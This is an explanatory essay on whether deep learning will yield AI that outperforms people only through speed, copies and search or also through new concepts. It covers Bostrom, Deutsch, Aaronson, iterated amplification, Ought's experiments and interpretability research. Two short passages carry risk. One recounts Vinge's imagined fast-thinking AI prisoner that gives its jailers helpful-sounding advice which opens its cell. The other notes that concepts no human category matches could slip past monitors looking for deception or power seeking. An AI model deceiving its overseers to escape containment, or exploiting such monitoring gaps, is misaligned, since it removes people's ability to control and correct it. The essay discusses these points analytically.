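# Whether deep learning is likely to produce AI that surpasses humans only through speed and compute

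## What it would mean to surpass humans only through speed and compute

Deep learning is the method behind almost all of today's leading artificial intelligence. Engineers use data or reward to adjust a very large network of simple numerical units until it does a task well. Some systems built this way already outperform people at particular tasks, and many researchers expect the number of such tasks to grow. They disagree about where the advantage comes from. An AI could outperform people by using ideas they already have but thinking faster, running in many copies and trying more possibilities, or it could do so by having better ideas.

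On the speed-only view, AI will surpass humans through speed, number of copies, memory and search, while its concepts stay at the human level. A concept here is a reusable way of grouping or describing things, such as "prime number" or "recession", that makes prediction, planning or proof easier. Whether deep learning is likely to produce this kind of AI depends partly on how neural networks acquire their concepts.

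### How a network comes by its concepts

*Learning from small data* gives a medical example, in which a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. Given one man's picture and one woman's, it could tell which was which about 97 times in 100. Doctors had not thought such photographs held this information.

A network of this kind takes in the brightness of each pixel as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input $h$ by a table of adjustable numbers $W$, adds further adjustable numbers $b$, and applies a simple bend $\sigma$, such as replacing negative values with zero:

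$$h_{\text{next}} = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

The last layer produces a single number, the estimated probability that the patient is male. Before training, the adjustable numbers (the weights, written together as $\theta$) are random and the estimates are worthless. Training needs an objective, a formula for how wrong the network is. With photographs $x_i$, true labels $y_i$ and a penalty $\ell$ for each wrong estimate, the objective is the average penalty:

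$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Gradient descent then computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower $L$, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. After many steps, the estimates become good. Language models are trained the same way, with the next word of a text as the label, and reinforcement learning uses a reward for success instead of a label.

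Nobody tells the network what to look for. The objective compares only the final estimate with the label, so the layers in between affect it only through that estimate. If some pattern in the blood vessels lowers the error, gradient descent will tend to strengthen whatever detects it, whether or not anyone has named the pattern. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes AI, including his own company's products, as "grown more than designed".

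This does not show that the resulting concepts will be foreign to people. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out that the theorems on what networks can represent set mathematical conditions such as continuity, but none about human intelligibility. They also expect language models' concepts to overlap heavily with human categories, since the models train mostly on what people have written. Finding out how large the overlap is requires examining trained systems.

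### Training compute, inference compute and search

Deep learning uses compute, short for computation, at two stages. Developers use training compute once, to fit the network. The trained system uses inference compute each time it works on a problem, and the amount can range from a single pass through the layers to days of written-out reasoning.

Much inference compute goes into search, which means generating and checking many candidate moves, answers or proofs before choosing one. Search can turn a weak ability into a strong one without giving the system any new ideas. Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts, and a reliable checker picks out the successes. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ of them is $1 - 0.99^k$, which passes 99% at about 460 attempts. But the number of possibilities grows quickly with each step searched.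 With 30 options at each step, looking six steps ahead means 729 million sequences. A good concept makes it unnecessary to examine most of them.

The claim that an AI "only won through compute" is therefore ambiguous. Extra inference compute usually lets a system do more work with the concepts it already has. Extra training compute may only reinforce familiar concepts, but training is also how new ones would form. The speed-only view holds only if the compute, in training or inference, went into speed and volume rather than into forming new concepts.

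### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction, dividing greater-than-human intellect into three possible forms. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

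Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from his book in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Speed could transform the world without any change in quality, so the speed-only view does not imply that AI will be weak.

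*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The guide suggests that collective intelligence is probably mostly a means to the other two, since a group has to divide the task and spend effort on communication, and a single mind of comparable total speed could usually do as well. The speed-only view therefore includes both speed and collective superintelligence but rules out quality superintelligence.

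Bostrom also held that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so they have the same "indirect reach" even if their immediate abilities differ. A sped-up human mind with a thousand subjective years to work might well design a qualitatively better one. This possibility weakens the speed-only view as a claim about the distant future, but the view is more interesting as a claim about the systems that deep learning itself produces.

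It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether it thinks better or only faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up equally, their interaction doesn't change. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think before each decision, so its decisions improve, and an observer might well call it more intelligent. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence of better concepts, and a test has to establish whether the decisions required better concepts or only more thinking time.

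### A test for the speed-only view

Suppose an AI beats the best people at a task, and those people are then given as much time, as many colleagues and as much paper as they want, but only concepts that some human had before the AI used them. If they could then match the AI, its advantage on that task was speed, in the broad sense that includes copies, memory and search. If they would still fail because they lacked an idea, at least part of the advantage lay in the AI's concepts.

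The test needs two restrictions. First, people may not carry out the network's arithmetic by hand. With unlimited paper they could reproduce any output that way without understanding it, so the speed-only view would be true of every system (some thinkers do argue, on roughly this ground, that all minds differ only in speed and memory). Second, people's stock of concepts has to stay fixed. Over a few centuries mathematicians would invent new ones, and an AI that reached a result first by inventing the same concepts would have surpassed them in more than speed.

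Nobody can run such an experiment in full, but AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a measure that makes part of it practical. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts who have time t for the task, on most cognitive tasks. A one-second AGI has to beat them at answering trivia and recognizing objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or making a scientific discovery. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat them at nearly everything, because longer projects almost always break down into shorter parts. He extends the measure to groups by defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any n people working together for time t. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working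 together for a year.

For a single task, "enough time and colleagues" can be expressed as quantities. Let $H(t, n)$ be the best result that $n$ experts reach in time $t$, and let $A$ be the AI's result. If $H$ reaches $A$ with, say, ten experts working for one year, then matching the AI takes ten expert-years, and dividing that by the AI's own working time gives a speed-up. If $H$ levels off below $A$ no matter how many experts work or for how long, speed is a poor explanation of the AI's lead.

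METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes this comparison for software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by how long a human expert would need for the tasks it completes about half the time. In January METR (2026) reported that on its original set of tasks the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The ratings are less reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In a March note, METR (2026) warned that results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices as models neared the top of the task set. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the runs. Even in principle, the scale can't include a task that no amount of human time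 could finish, because every task on it needs a human completion time.

Measuring a task by how long it takes a human also leaves out what the human did in that time. In the discussion under Ngo's proposal, a commenter recalled working for a month or two on a strange new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The commenter spent most of that time developing their own concepts for the device, and could then answer questions about it in a second. They expected language models to follow a very long novel easily, but thought this kind of work would stay "forever beyond" them without new algorithms. Ngo replied that a month of new lidar research is a one-month task. That seems a fair way to rate difficulty. But a task can take an expert a month because there is a lot to read or because the expert has to invent something, and only the second kind of task is much help in judging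 the speed-only view.

### Existing, teachable and unteachable concepts

One therefore has to describe the concepts an AI used as well as measure how long it took. A three-step scale is enough to describe the concepts for most purposes.

An existing concept is one that at least one human had before the AI used it. For example, a program that watches a bakery's ovens and throws out loaves that rose for too long uses the bakers' own concept of over-risen dough, but spots it faster and on more trays. If an AI combines a concept known only to a few chemists with another known only to a few economists, it has shown wide reading and a good memory, which the speed-only view allows.

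A teachable new concept is one that no human had but that people can learn once shown it. Suppose the same program finds that many failed loaves come from dough that rises quickly for twenty minutes and then stalls. Bakers had blamed these failures on a dozen separate causes, and none had grouped them together. Within a week of hearing about the stall, an apprentice can spot it. The program had a better concept than the bakers for that task, so the speed-only view fails, even though the bakers have now caught up.

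An unteachable concept is one that an AI uses and that people cannot learn, even with time and help. Writers often call such concepts alien, and Chris Olah, who studies the insides of networks, has drawn a curve on which they become dominant once a network passes the human level. Pierucci and colleagues study a related possibility, that a language model uses distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They distinguish this from ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand once they see them. Part of their case is that there are only countably many finite descriptions, while an idealized network with infinitely many internal states has uncountably many possible ways of sorting those states, so most of the sortings have no description. The mathematics is sound but proves little about real networks, which have finitely many states. Nearly all of those sortings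 are also arbitrary and play no part in what a network does, as Pierucci and colleagues say. And a concept can be teachable even if it has no description, just as people learn to recognize thousands of faces that they could not describe.

The retinal photographs are a real case that is hard to classify. Sex is an existing concept, but whatever the network detected in the eye was not part of ophthalmology. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports a model trained on 84,743 photographs that classified 86.5% of its internal test set correctly, and notes that clinicians knew of no distinct differences between male and female retinas. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, ophthalmologists cannot tell the two apart above chance. Speed of thought does not explain the network's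 success, because more time would hardly help someone who does not know where to look. Yet researchers soon looked for features that people could use, as in a letter by Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. If some weighted mixture of familiar measurements is enough to predict sex, the network had mainly searched through more photographs than any doctor could. If the prediction requires a visual pattern that nobody had singled out, the network had a new concept, which is teachable if doctors can learn to see the pattern.

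### Whether there is a human level to surpass

All of this assumes that "the human level" is meaningful, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that it means very little as a measure of general intelligence. The standard shifts. People saw mastery of chess as a peak of intelligence until machines achieved it. The standard is also vague, because nobody has a principled way to weigh strengths against weaknesses. One could compute a weighted score across every kind of task, but equally reasonable weights could give a very different score. And it is arguably unprincipled to judge all minds by the particular pattern of things that humans happen to do well.

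They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unlike any person's, sometimes within a single field. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to reach goals in many environments, and argue that there are far too many goals and environments to rank on one scale, so neither a bizarre mistake nor a brilliant result shows how intelligent a system is in general.

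The argument is convincing against any claim that AI as a whole stands above or below people as a whole, but it is much weaker against a comparison on one task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves describe machines as outperforming people in particular domains, and within a domain one can still ask whether people could close the gap with more time and the concepts they already have. The answer may differ from task to task. The speed-only view then becomes a claim about the tasks on which AI pulls ahead, and it doesn't require a moment when AI overtakes humanity in general. Pachocki points out that an AI can become very useful or very dangerous by exceeding enough human abilities, without exceeding all of them.

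### Why the answer matters

If an AI reasons with familiar concepts, people can check its work by taking longer. A team may need a year to go through an hour of its reasoning. If it ran at a million times human speed, people could read only a sample, but they could follow and judge whatever they read. If the concepts are unfamiliar, extra time may not be enough, though checkers can first learn any concepts that can be taught.

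Concepts that humans could not be taught would be a problem especially for the people who supervise AI systems. Pierucci and colleagues observe that monitoring relies on categories that humans can specify, such as deception or power seeking, so a distinction that affects a system's behaviour but matches no human category could go undetected. They present this as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it in a model. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can verify each step of a formal proof even if nobody understands the idea behind it. No such checker exists for a business plan or a proposed law, so people would have to decide how far to trust reasoning they could not follow.

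## The thought experiment of a human mind run faster

In the simplest version of the speed-only view, someone copies a human mind onto faster hardware without training it or changing anything else. Anything the copy does better than the original is therefore due to its speed.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used such a mind to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, so that three years for the prisoner last about a minute and a half for them. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that also opened the door.

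Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed. He found it hard to describe, so he imagined a dog's mind running at high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He plainly expected the answer to be no, though he added that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

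Vinge suspected that people have a similar problem. Later in the essay he says that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape within a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, this would take about a day.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, was more hopeful about speed, but he started with an exceptional mind. He imagined an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If equally fast copies of other great minds could all talk to one another, Aaronson thought, ordinary people would soon have little intellectual work left except understanding and carrying out the copies' proposals.

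The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that the number of possible scientific theories must grow exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. Faster thinking also wouldn't speed up experiments. Aaronson answered that the copy would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possibilities before being sped up. That seems right, but it leaves open how much the same talent would achieve in a thousand years. In the discussion below the debate, Ernie Davis proposed speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and evolution, and expected the result to be thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that anyone could know how much more a sped-up Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

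The fast Einstein is an imperfect example of the speed-only view, because it would surpass other physicists through new concepts as well as speed. Within a week it would be using curved spacetime, an idea no physicist had in 1904, and physicists restricted to the concepts of 1904 could not have matched it however long they worked. The thought experiment keeps the mind's way of thinking at the human level, but its concepts would go beyond that level unless it never had a new idea.

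### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that minds cannot differ in anything deeper than speed and memory. He made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages. He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, asked him to explain his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

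1. A brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory. A special circuit for love or for mathematical insight is no exception, since it too only receives signals and sends others, and an artificial part could compute the same ones.
3. People can add speed and memory. They have long done so with pencil and paper, and if someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that technology to speed up their own thinking.
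4. People are also "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained at all. To suppose a realm that only superhumans could understand is, for Deutsch, to appeal to the supernatural.
5. It follows that no alien or AI can have a concept that people are inherently unable to grasp.

Aaronson had defended a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). The simplest theoretical machines, called finite automata, have a fixed memory and can't do everything a Turing machine can, which is the standard model of a general computer. But this kind of computing power has a ceiling, because past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though at different speeds. He concluded that if future minds were humans thinking at ten thousand times our rate, we could still understand their history by playing it in extreme slow motion.

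Deutsch's claims about hardware are the stronger part of his argument, but they don't rule out large differences between minds. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind, despite its smaller memory, if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. This is much like Vinge's rewired dog. If Deutsch is right, an ape differs from a physicist mainly in its program, and two minds with equally universal hardware can differ as much as apes and people do.

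The argument then depends on whether people are universal explainers. Deutsch argues that if they were not, part of the world would be inexplicable, but Rees had suggested only that part of it might be inexplicable to humans. One commenter on the passages from Deutsch's book noted that if there were something people could not think of, they would have no direct way to find out. Another objected that computing something is different from understanding it. A small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false, without knowing why anyone would want to, and could not work the rules out again after forgetting them.

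More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people have trouble finding the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asked whether these adults could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch thought they could, apart from those with damaged brains, but said they might first have to absorb much of an unfamiliar intellectual culture. So a person may be able in principle to understand a concept but still need years of study to do so.

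Even if Deutsch is right on every point, he has ruled out only concepts that humans could never be taught. A universal explainer can learn any concept, but it doesn't already have them all. An AI could have thousands of teachable concepts that no human had thought of, which would make the speed-only view false without contradicting any step of his argument.

### How much a factor of 10,000 buys

Deutsch grants one exception, which is that people could not solve some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, within the age of the universe. This exception covers a great deal. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, introduces the field that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. He considers some of these gaps so large that they are differences in kind,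 like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The most important distinction is between polynomial growth, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and exponential growth, such as $2^n$.

Imagine a panel with $n$ on-off switches and a lamp that lights up for exactly one setting of them. With no other information, the only method is to try the settings, and there are $2^n$. A person who tries one per second gets through about 31.5 million in a year, which is enough for about 25 switches. A mind 10,000 times faster does 10,000 years of this work in a year. But each added switch doubles the work, so the number of extra switches it can handle is only

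$$\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$$

It manages about 38. A million such minds working side by side would add another 20.

Now suppose the panel comes with a list of clues, enough to determine the answer. Each clue names a group of switches and states whether an odd or an even number of them are on. Clues can be added together to make new ones. If an odd number of switches 1, 2 and 3 are on, and an even number of switches 1 and 4 are on, then an odd number of switches 2, 3 and 4 must be on, and this new clue no longer involves switch 1. Eliminating one switch after another in this way solves the panel in roughly $n^3$ steps. At one step per second, a person of ordinary speed can now solve a panel of about 316 switches in a year. The fast mind, if it never thinks of adding clues, can still handle only 38. To catch up by trial and error, it would need to be faster by a further factor of $2^{278}$,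 a number with 84 digits.

Aaronson gives a similar example from logic. Anyone who understands counting can see, without trying any arrangements, that 1,001 pigeons do not fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. But when researchers wrote this out as a logical formula and gave it to the standard solving programs of the time, the programs tried one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of holes. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid this exponential growth.

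Concepts also explain how a mind of limited size can do so much. A table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation could pass for a person without containing any concepts, but Aaronson points out that it would not fit in the observable universe. To explain how a compact program could do the same, we have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can reason with them. If a system does well with modest compute, its concepts are probably part of the reason.

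But better methods do not always exist. Nobody has a fast general method for the traveling salesman problem, and most theorists believe there is none. Aaronson stresses that the problems his field calls intractable seem at least as hard for people as for computers, so even a mind with excellent concepts might be unable to solve them efficiently. And for much useful work, the time required does not grow exponentially with the size of the task. If it grows with the square of the size, a mind 10,000 times faster can handle tasks 100 times as large in the same time, and it can read 10,000 times as many documents.

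### Whether quality is only a great deal of speed

In 2014, members of the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed whether a mind of higher quality is just a much faster one, since a person with enough paper could eventually carry out the better mind's program by hand.

One participant answered that steady gains in speed gradually reduce the time a system needs for each task, while gains in quality suddenly reduce the time for some tasks. For example, an engineer may want to split a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, and may accept any answer within 15% of the best. Making an approximate method 10% faster saves a little time on every such problem. But if the old method only got within 20% of the best and someone improves it to 15%, a job that used to require a very long search suddenly becomes quick.

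Another participant pointed out that a better method can look like more speed, as when an algorithm that needed $n^2$ steps is replaced by one that needs about $n \log_2 n$. For a single task of fixed size the two are interchangeable, since enough extra speed will always match the better method. But they differ when the size changes. The better algorithm takes about 100 times fewer steps when $n$ is 1,000 and about 50,000 times fewer when $n$ is a million, while a faster processor gives the same speedup at every size.

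The best answer in the exchange was about who chooses the program. One member suggested that a monkey with an unlimited computer may know that it wants bananas but will have no idea what to run. Similarly, a person could carry out the program of a better mind if somebody supplied it, but whoever supplied it would already have done the part that required the better mind.

### Superhuman through numbers alone

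Some AI safety researchers have tried to design systems that would be superhuman only because they combine very many human-level steps. They hope these systems would keep the good intentions of the people they are based on. The best-known design is Paul Christiano's iterated amplification. It starts with a person, or a model that imitates one, who has perhaps a day to answer a hard question. The person splits the question into easier ones, hands these to copies of themselves and combines the answers. The copies can split their questions further. Developers then train a new model to give the whole group's answers directly, and copies of that model form the next group.

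If every member consults two others, a tree of 100 levels has about $10^{30}$ members. About a hundred rounds of training would be enough to approximate it, without any step needing anyone smarter than a person, provided that the training lost nothing along the way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe, objected in 2018 that some insights do not break into pieces this small. His example was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out the full table of second derivatives. He could not see how the group would ever invent this method if each member started the day knowing only arithmetic, was bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and then stopped for good. He had chosen the method because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone without calculus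 to use it in a design. The members could still produce it by blindly running a program that understood calculus, but then each would be like a dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would not shape the result, because none of them would know what it was for.

Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had only a short time to think. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far mental work can be divided, and he wanted to settle this with experiments on simpler tasks. Yudkowsky granted that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty.

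That concession matters for the speed-only view because it means speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Ten expert-years can be one expert working for ten years or 3,650 experts working for a day each. Only the single expert has time to develop a difficult concept and then think with it. A fast mind has that time too, but a crowd of short-lived minds has to pass on every idea in notes that a newcomer can absorb within a day.

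### What happened when people tried it

Ought, a research non-profit, ran experiments of this kind with human participants and no machine learning. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) describes the goal as finding out whether iterated amplification and related schemes are viable.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes one experiment, a relay, as collaborative programming on mathematical puzzles. Each player built on the work of earlier players. They solved one puzzle quickly, but seven people in succession failed to solve another, though they made real progress on it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) draws no conclusion about the larger question. The groups found the problems hard, and it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was the reason.

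The other experiment produced firmer numbers. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, split the task of judging claims about Roger Ebert's movie reviews into steps. An expert read a full review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting points and quotations, and a second expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and not the review, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

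With two-level trees, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. But Ought chose the cut-offs for a passing step after seeing the data, and two other choices lowered accuracy to 59% and 55%. The results did not show whether two levels were better than one.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", but Ebert's reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered through the text, so no short quotation could convey it to a judge who saw only one step. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of understanding, which comes from having the whole thing in view, and this is a small example of it. Ought expected larger trees to help, and trees averaging about four steps are a very weak test of a design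 meant to use astronomically many.

Dividing a task also creates more chances for error. In *Factored Cognition*, the research collective EleutherAI reports testing GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on nested arithmetic. The model got 66% of the simplest problems right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, it got 17% right in steps and under 2% directly. Working in steps helped at every depth, but a single wrong step could make the final answer wrong. Such errors are probably a smaller obstacle than lost context, since better models make fewer mistakes and members of a group can check one another's work.

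### From a possible mind to a trained one

Aaronson chose a sped-up Einstein to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If the brain's work is computation, a fast copy of a human mind can exist, and it would be formidable even if it thought the same way. The thought experiment goes no further, and Aaronson does not expect future AI to work by slavishly emulating people. Pinker observed that nobody was building AI by mapping Einstein's brain.

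Deutsch's universality argument concerns what people could learn from another mind. It leaves open which concepts a trained network will form, so it isn't a forecast about deep learning either. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin list the claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI among the points of a talk. Deutsch regards a true general AI as a person, and he doesn't think programs that get better at imitating people lead to one.

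There is also no obvious reason for training to stop at the human level of insight. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson noted that the width of the birth canal and a limited energy supply constrained the size of the human brain, and that evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory. A network in a data center has neither of these limits, and its developers can train it directly on number theory.

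Even training a network to imitate people may not produce human concepts at high speed, because exact imitation is hard. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to pass for human under the closest examination would need all the human abilities in addition to its own, and would probably be smarter than the people it imitated. Christiano agreed. A mind with exactly human concepts and extra speed would therefore be hard to build even on purpose, and developers who reward a network only for solving problems are not trying to build one.

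## Image-recognition networks and the argument over human and alien concepts

A network trained only to give right answers might learn much the same concepts as people, or very different ones. Researchers first studied this question closely in networks that recognize images. Most of these networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog. AlexNet made the approach famous in 2012. Two years later, Google's InceptionV1 had more layers and made less than half as many errors. Both networks received only photographs and labels, so any detector for fur or wheels had to develop during training.

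### What the neurons detect

A neuron here is one of the network's numerical units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers can search for the image that activates it most strongly. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, describes the method in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). It works like training in reverse: the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Each step moves the image $x$ in the direction that raises the activation $a_j$ of neuron $j$:

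$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \nabla_x a_j(x)$$

The resulting images show edges, curves and patches of color in the early layers. Later layers combine these into larger features, sometimes in much the way a programmer might. For example, several networks recognize a dog facing either way by detecting left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then merging the two. Other late neurons detect odder things, and Shah joked about finding a detector for "lemon tennis balls".

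### Olah's curve

While leading a team at OpenAI, Chris Olah drew a curve showing how easy networks are to understand as they become more capable. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was pretty accurate.

The curve starts high because the simplest models are easy to interpret. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, and anyone can see what the numbers mean. Larger models are much harder to interpret. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly match. Still stronger models can express the right concepts, and the curve rises again. As an example, Olah said that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. He expected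 the rise to continue until about human level. After that, he thought, concepts would stay crisp but become "quite alien", and the curve would fall.

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, would lie on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the falling part of the curve to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can learn them but take more and more work to learn. These new concepts would become unteachable only when the work was more than a person could manage. Hubinger suspected that the decline came from assuming an unaided human reader. Someone with help like that of Christiano's amplification scheme might be able to keep up.

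If the curve is right, the speed-only view is roughly true of AI near the peak but false well beyond it. But Olah had evidence only for the part below human level, and even there the comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet is weak evidence. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post a year later, pointed out that the classifiers' concepts only appeared to be close to human ones, since nobody had a good account of how the networks built them. A wide enough search for the image that most activates a neuron produces bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. Filan also noted that a concept can be simple and still be hard to find. People easily understand human concepts, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from a brain's wiring.

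### Why training should go beyond human concepts

There is also a general argument that does not depend on the curve. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the error, so a human concept will form only if it lowers the error about as well as the alternatives that training could find. Human concepts developed under other pressures. People have to pass them on in words, can keep only a few things in mind at once, see color with three kinds of receptor, and notice what matters for their needs. In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo argues that there may be many ways of dividing up reality, and that observers from another planet might well notice different things from the ones people have words for.

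The limit on human memory alone could make a large difference. Suppose a photograph contains 1,001 faint cues to a yes-or-no question, and each cue, independently of the rest, points to the right answer 55% of the time. Someone who can track only five cues and goes with the majority will be right about 59% of the time. Using 101 cues raises this to about 84%, and using all 1,001 raises it to over 99.9%. Real cues overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but a network could still make good use of a concept made of a thousand weak cues that a person could not apply. As with the retinal photographs, whether such a concept would count as new depends on whether people already knew the cues.

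The training objective doesn't mark the human level, either. Gradient descent keeps lowering the error where it can, whether the network is worse or better than people at the task. The exception is a task where people's judgments are the standard. A network trained on ImageNet gets its best score by agreeing with the people who labeled the photographs, so training does little to push it toward a better category than "dog". The network that predicted sex from retinal photographs wasn't limited in this way, because its labels did not come from anyone's reading of the photographs.

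Del Rivo adds two reasons to expect that better concepts exist for a network to find. Some abstractions may be more useful than any that people have, and the true structure of the world may be very different from how people ordinarily describe it. But new concepts can be hard to apply. Calculating a cannonball's path with quantum mechanics would take far more work than with classical mechanics, and for most purposes it would be no better. A good new concept can also make many problems easier to solve, as when a mathematician sees that a strange problem is a case of a structure they already know.

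This argument makes an exact match with human concepts very unlikely. It is less decisive against the speed-only view, because a difference in concepts counts against that view only if it is part of the reason the AI does better. For example, excluding a few stools from its concept of a chair would not make a network better than humans.

### Patterns that look like noise

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which showed that networks can do well with patterns that people don't use. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misclassifies it. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the alterations contained real information, whereas many researchers had treated the mistakes as glitches.

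To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose another category at random, such as "cat", and changed the pixels by no more than a very small amount until a trained network classified the image as a cat. They then labeled the altered photograph "cat" and added it to a new training set. To a person, almost every picture in the set looked mislabeled. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with normal labels.

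On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. Guessing would have scored 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6%. A harder version of the experiment relabeled every category as the next one on the list, so that the visible content of each picture consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The networks still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

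Ordinary photographs therefore contain faint patterns that predict the category, carry over to new photographs, and play no part in how people describe what they see. The networks used these patterns even though they were trained on human labels. This supports the claim that training rewards success rather than similarity to human thought.

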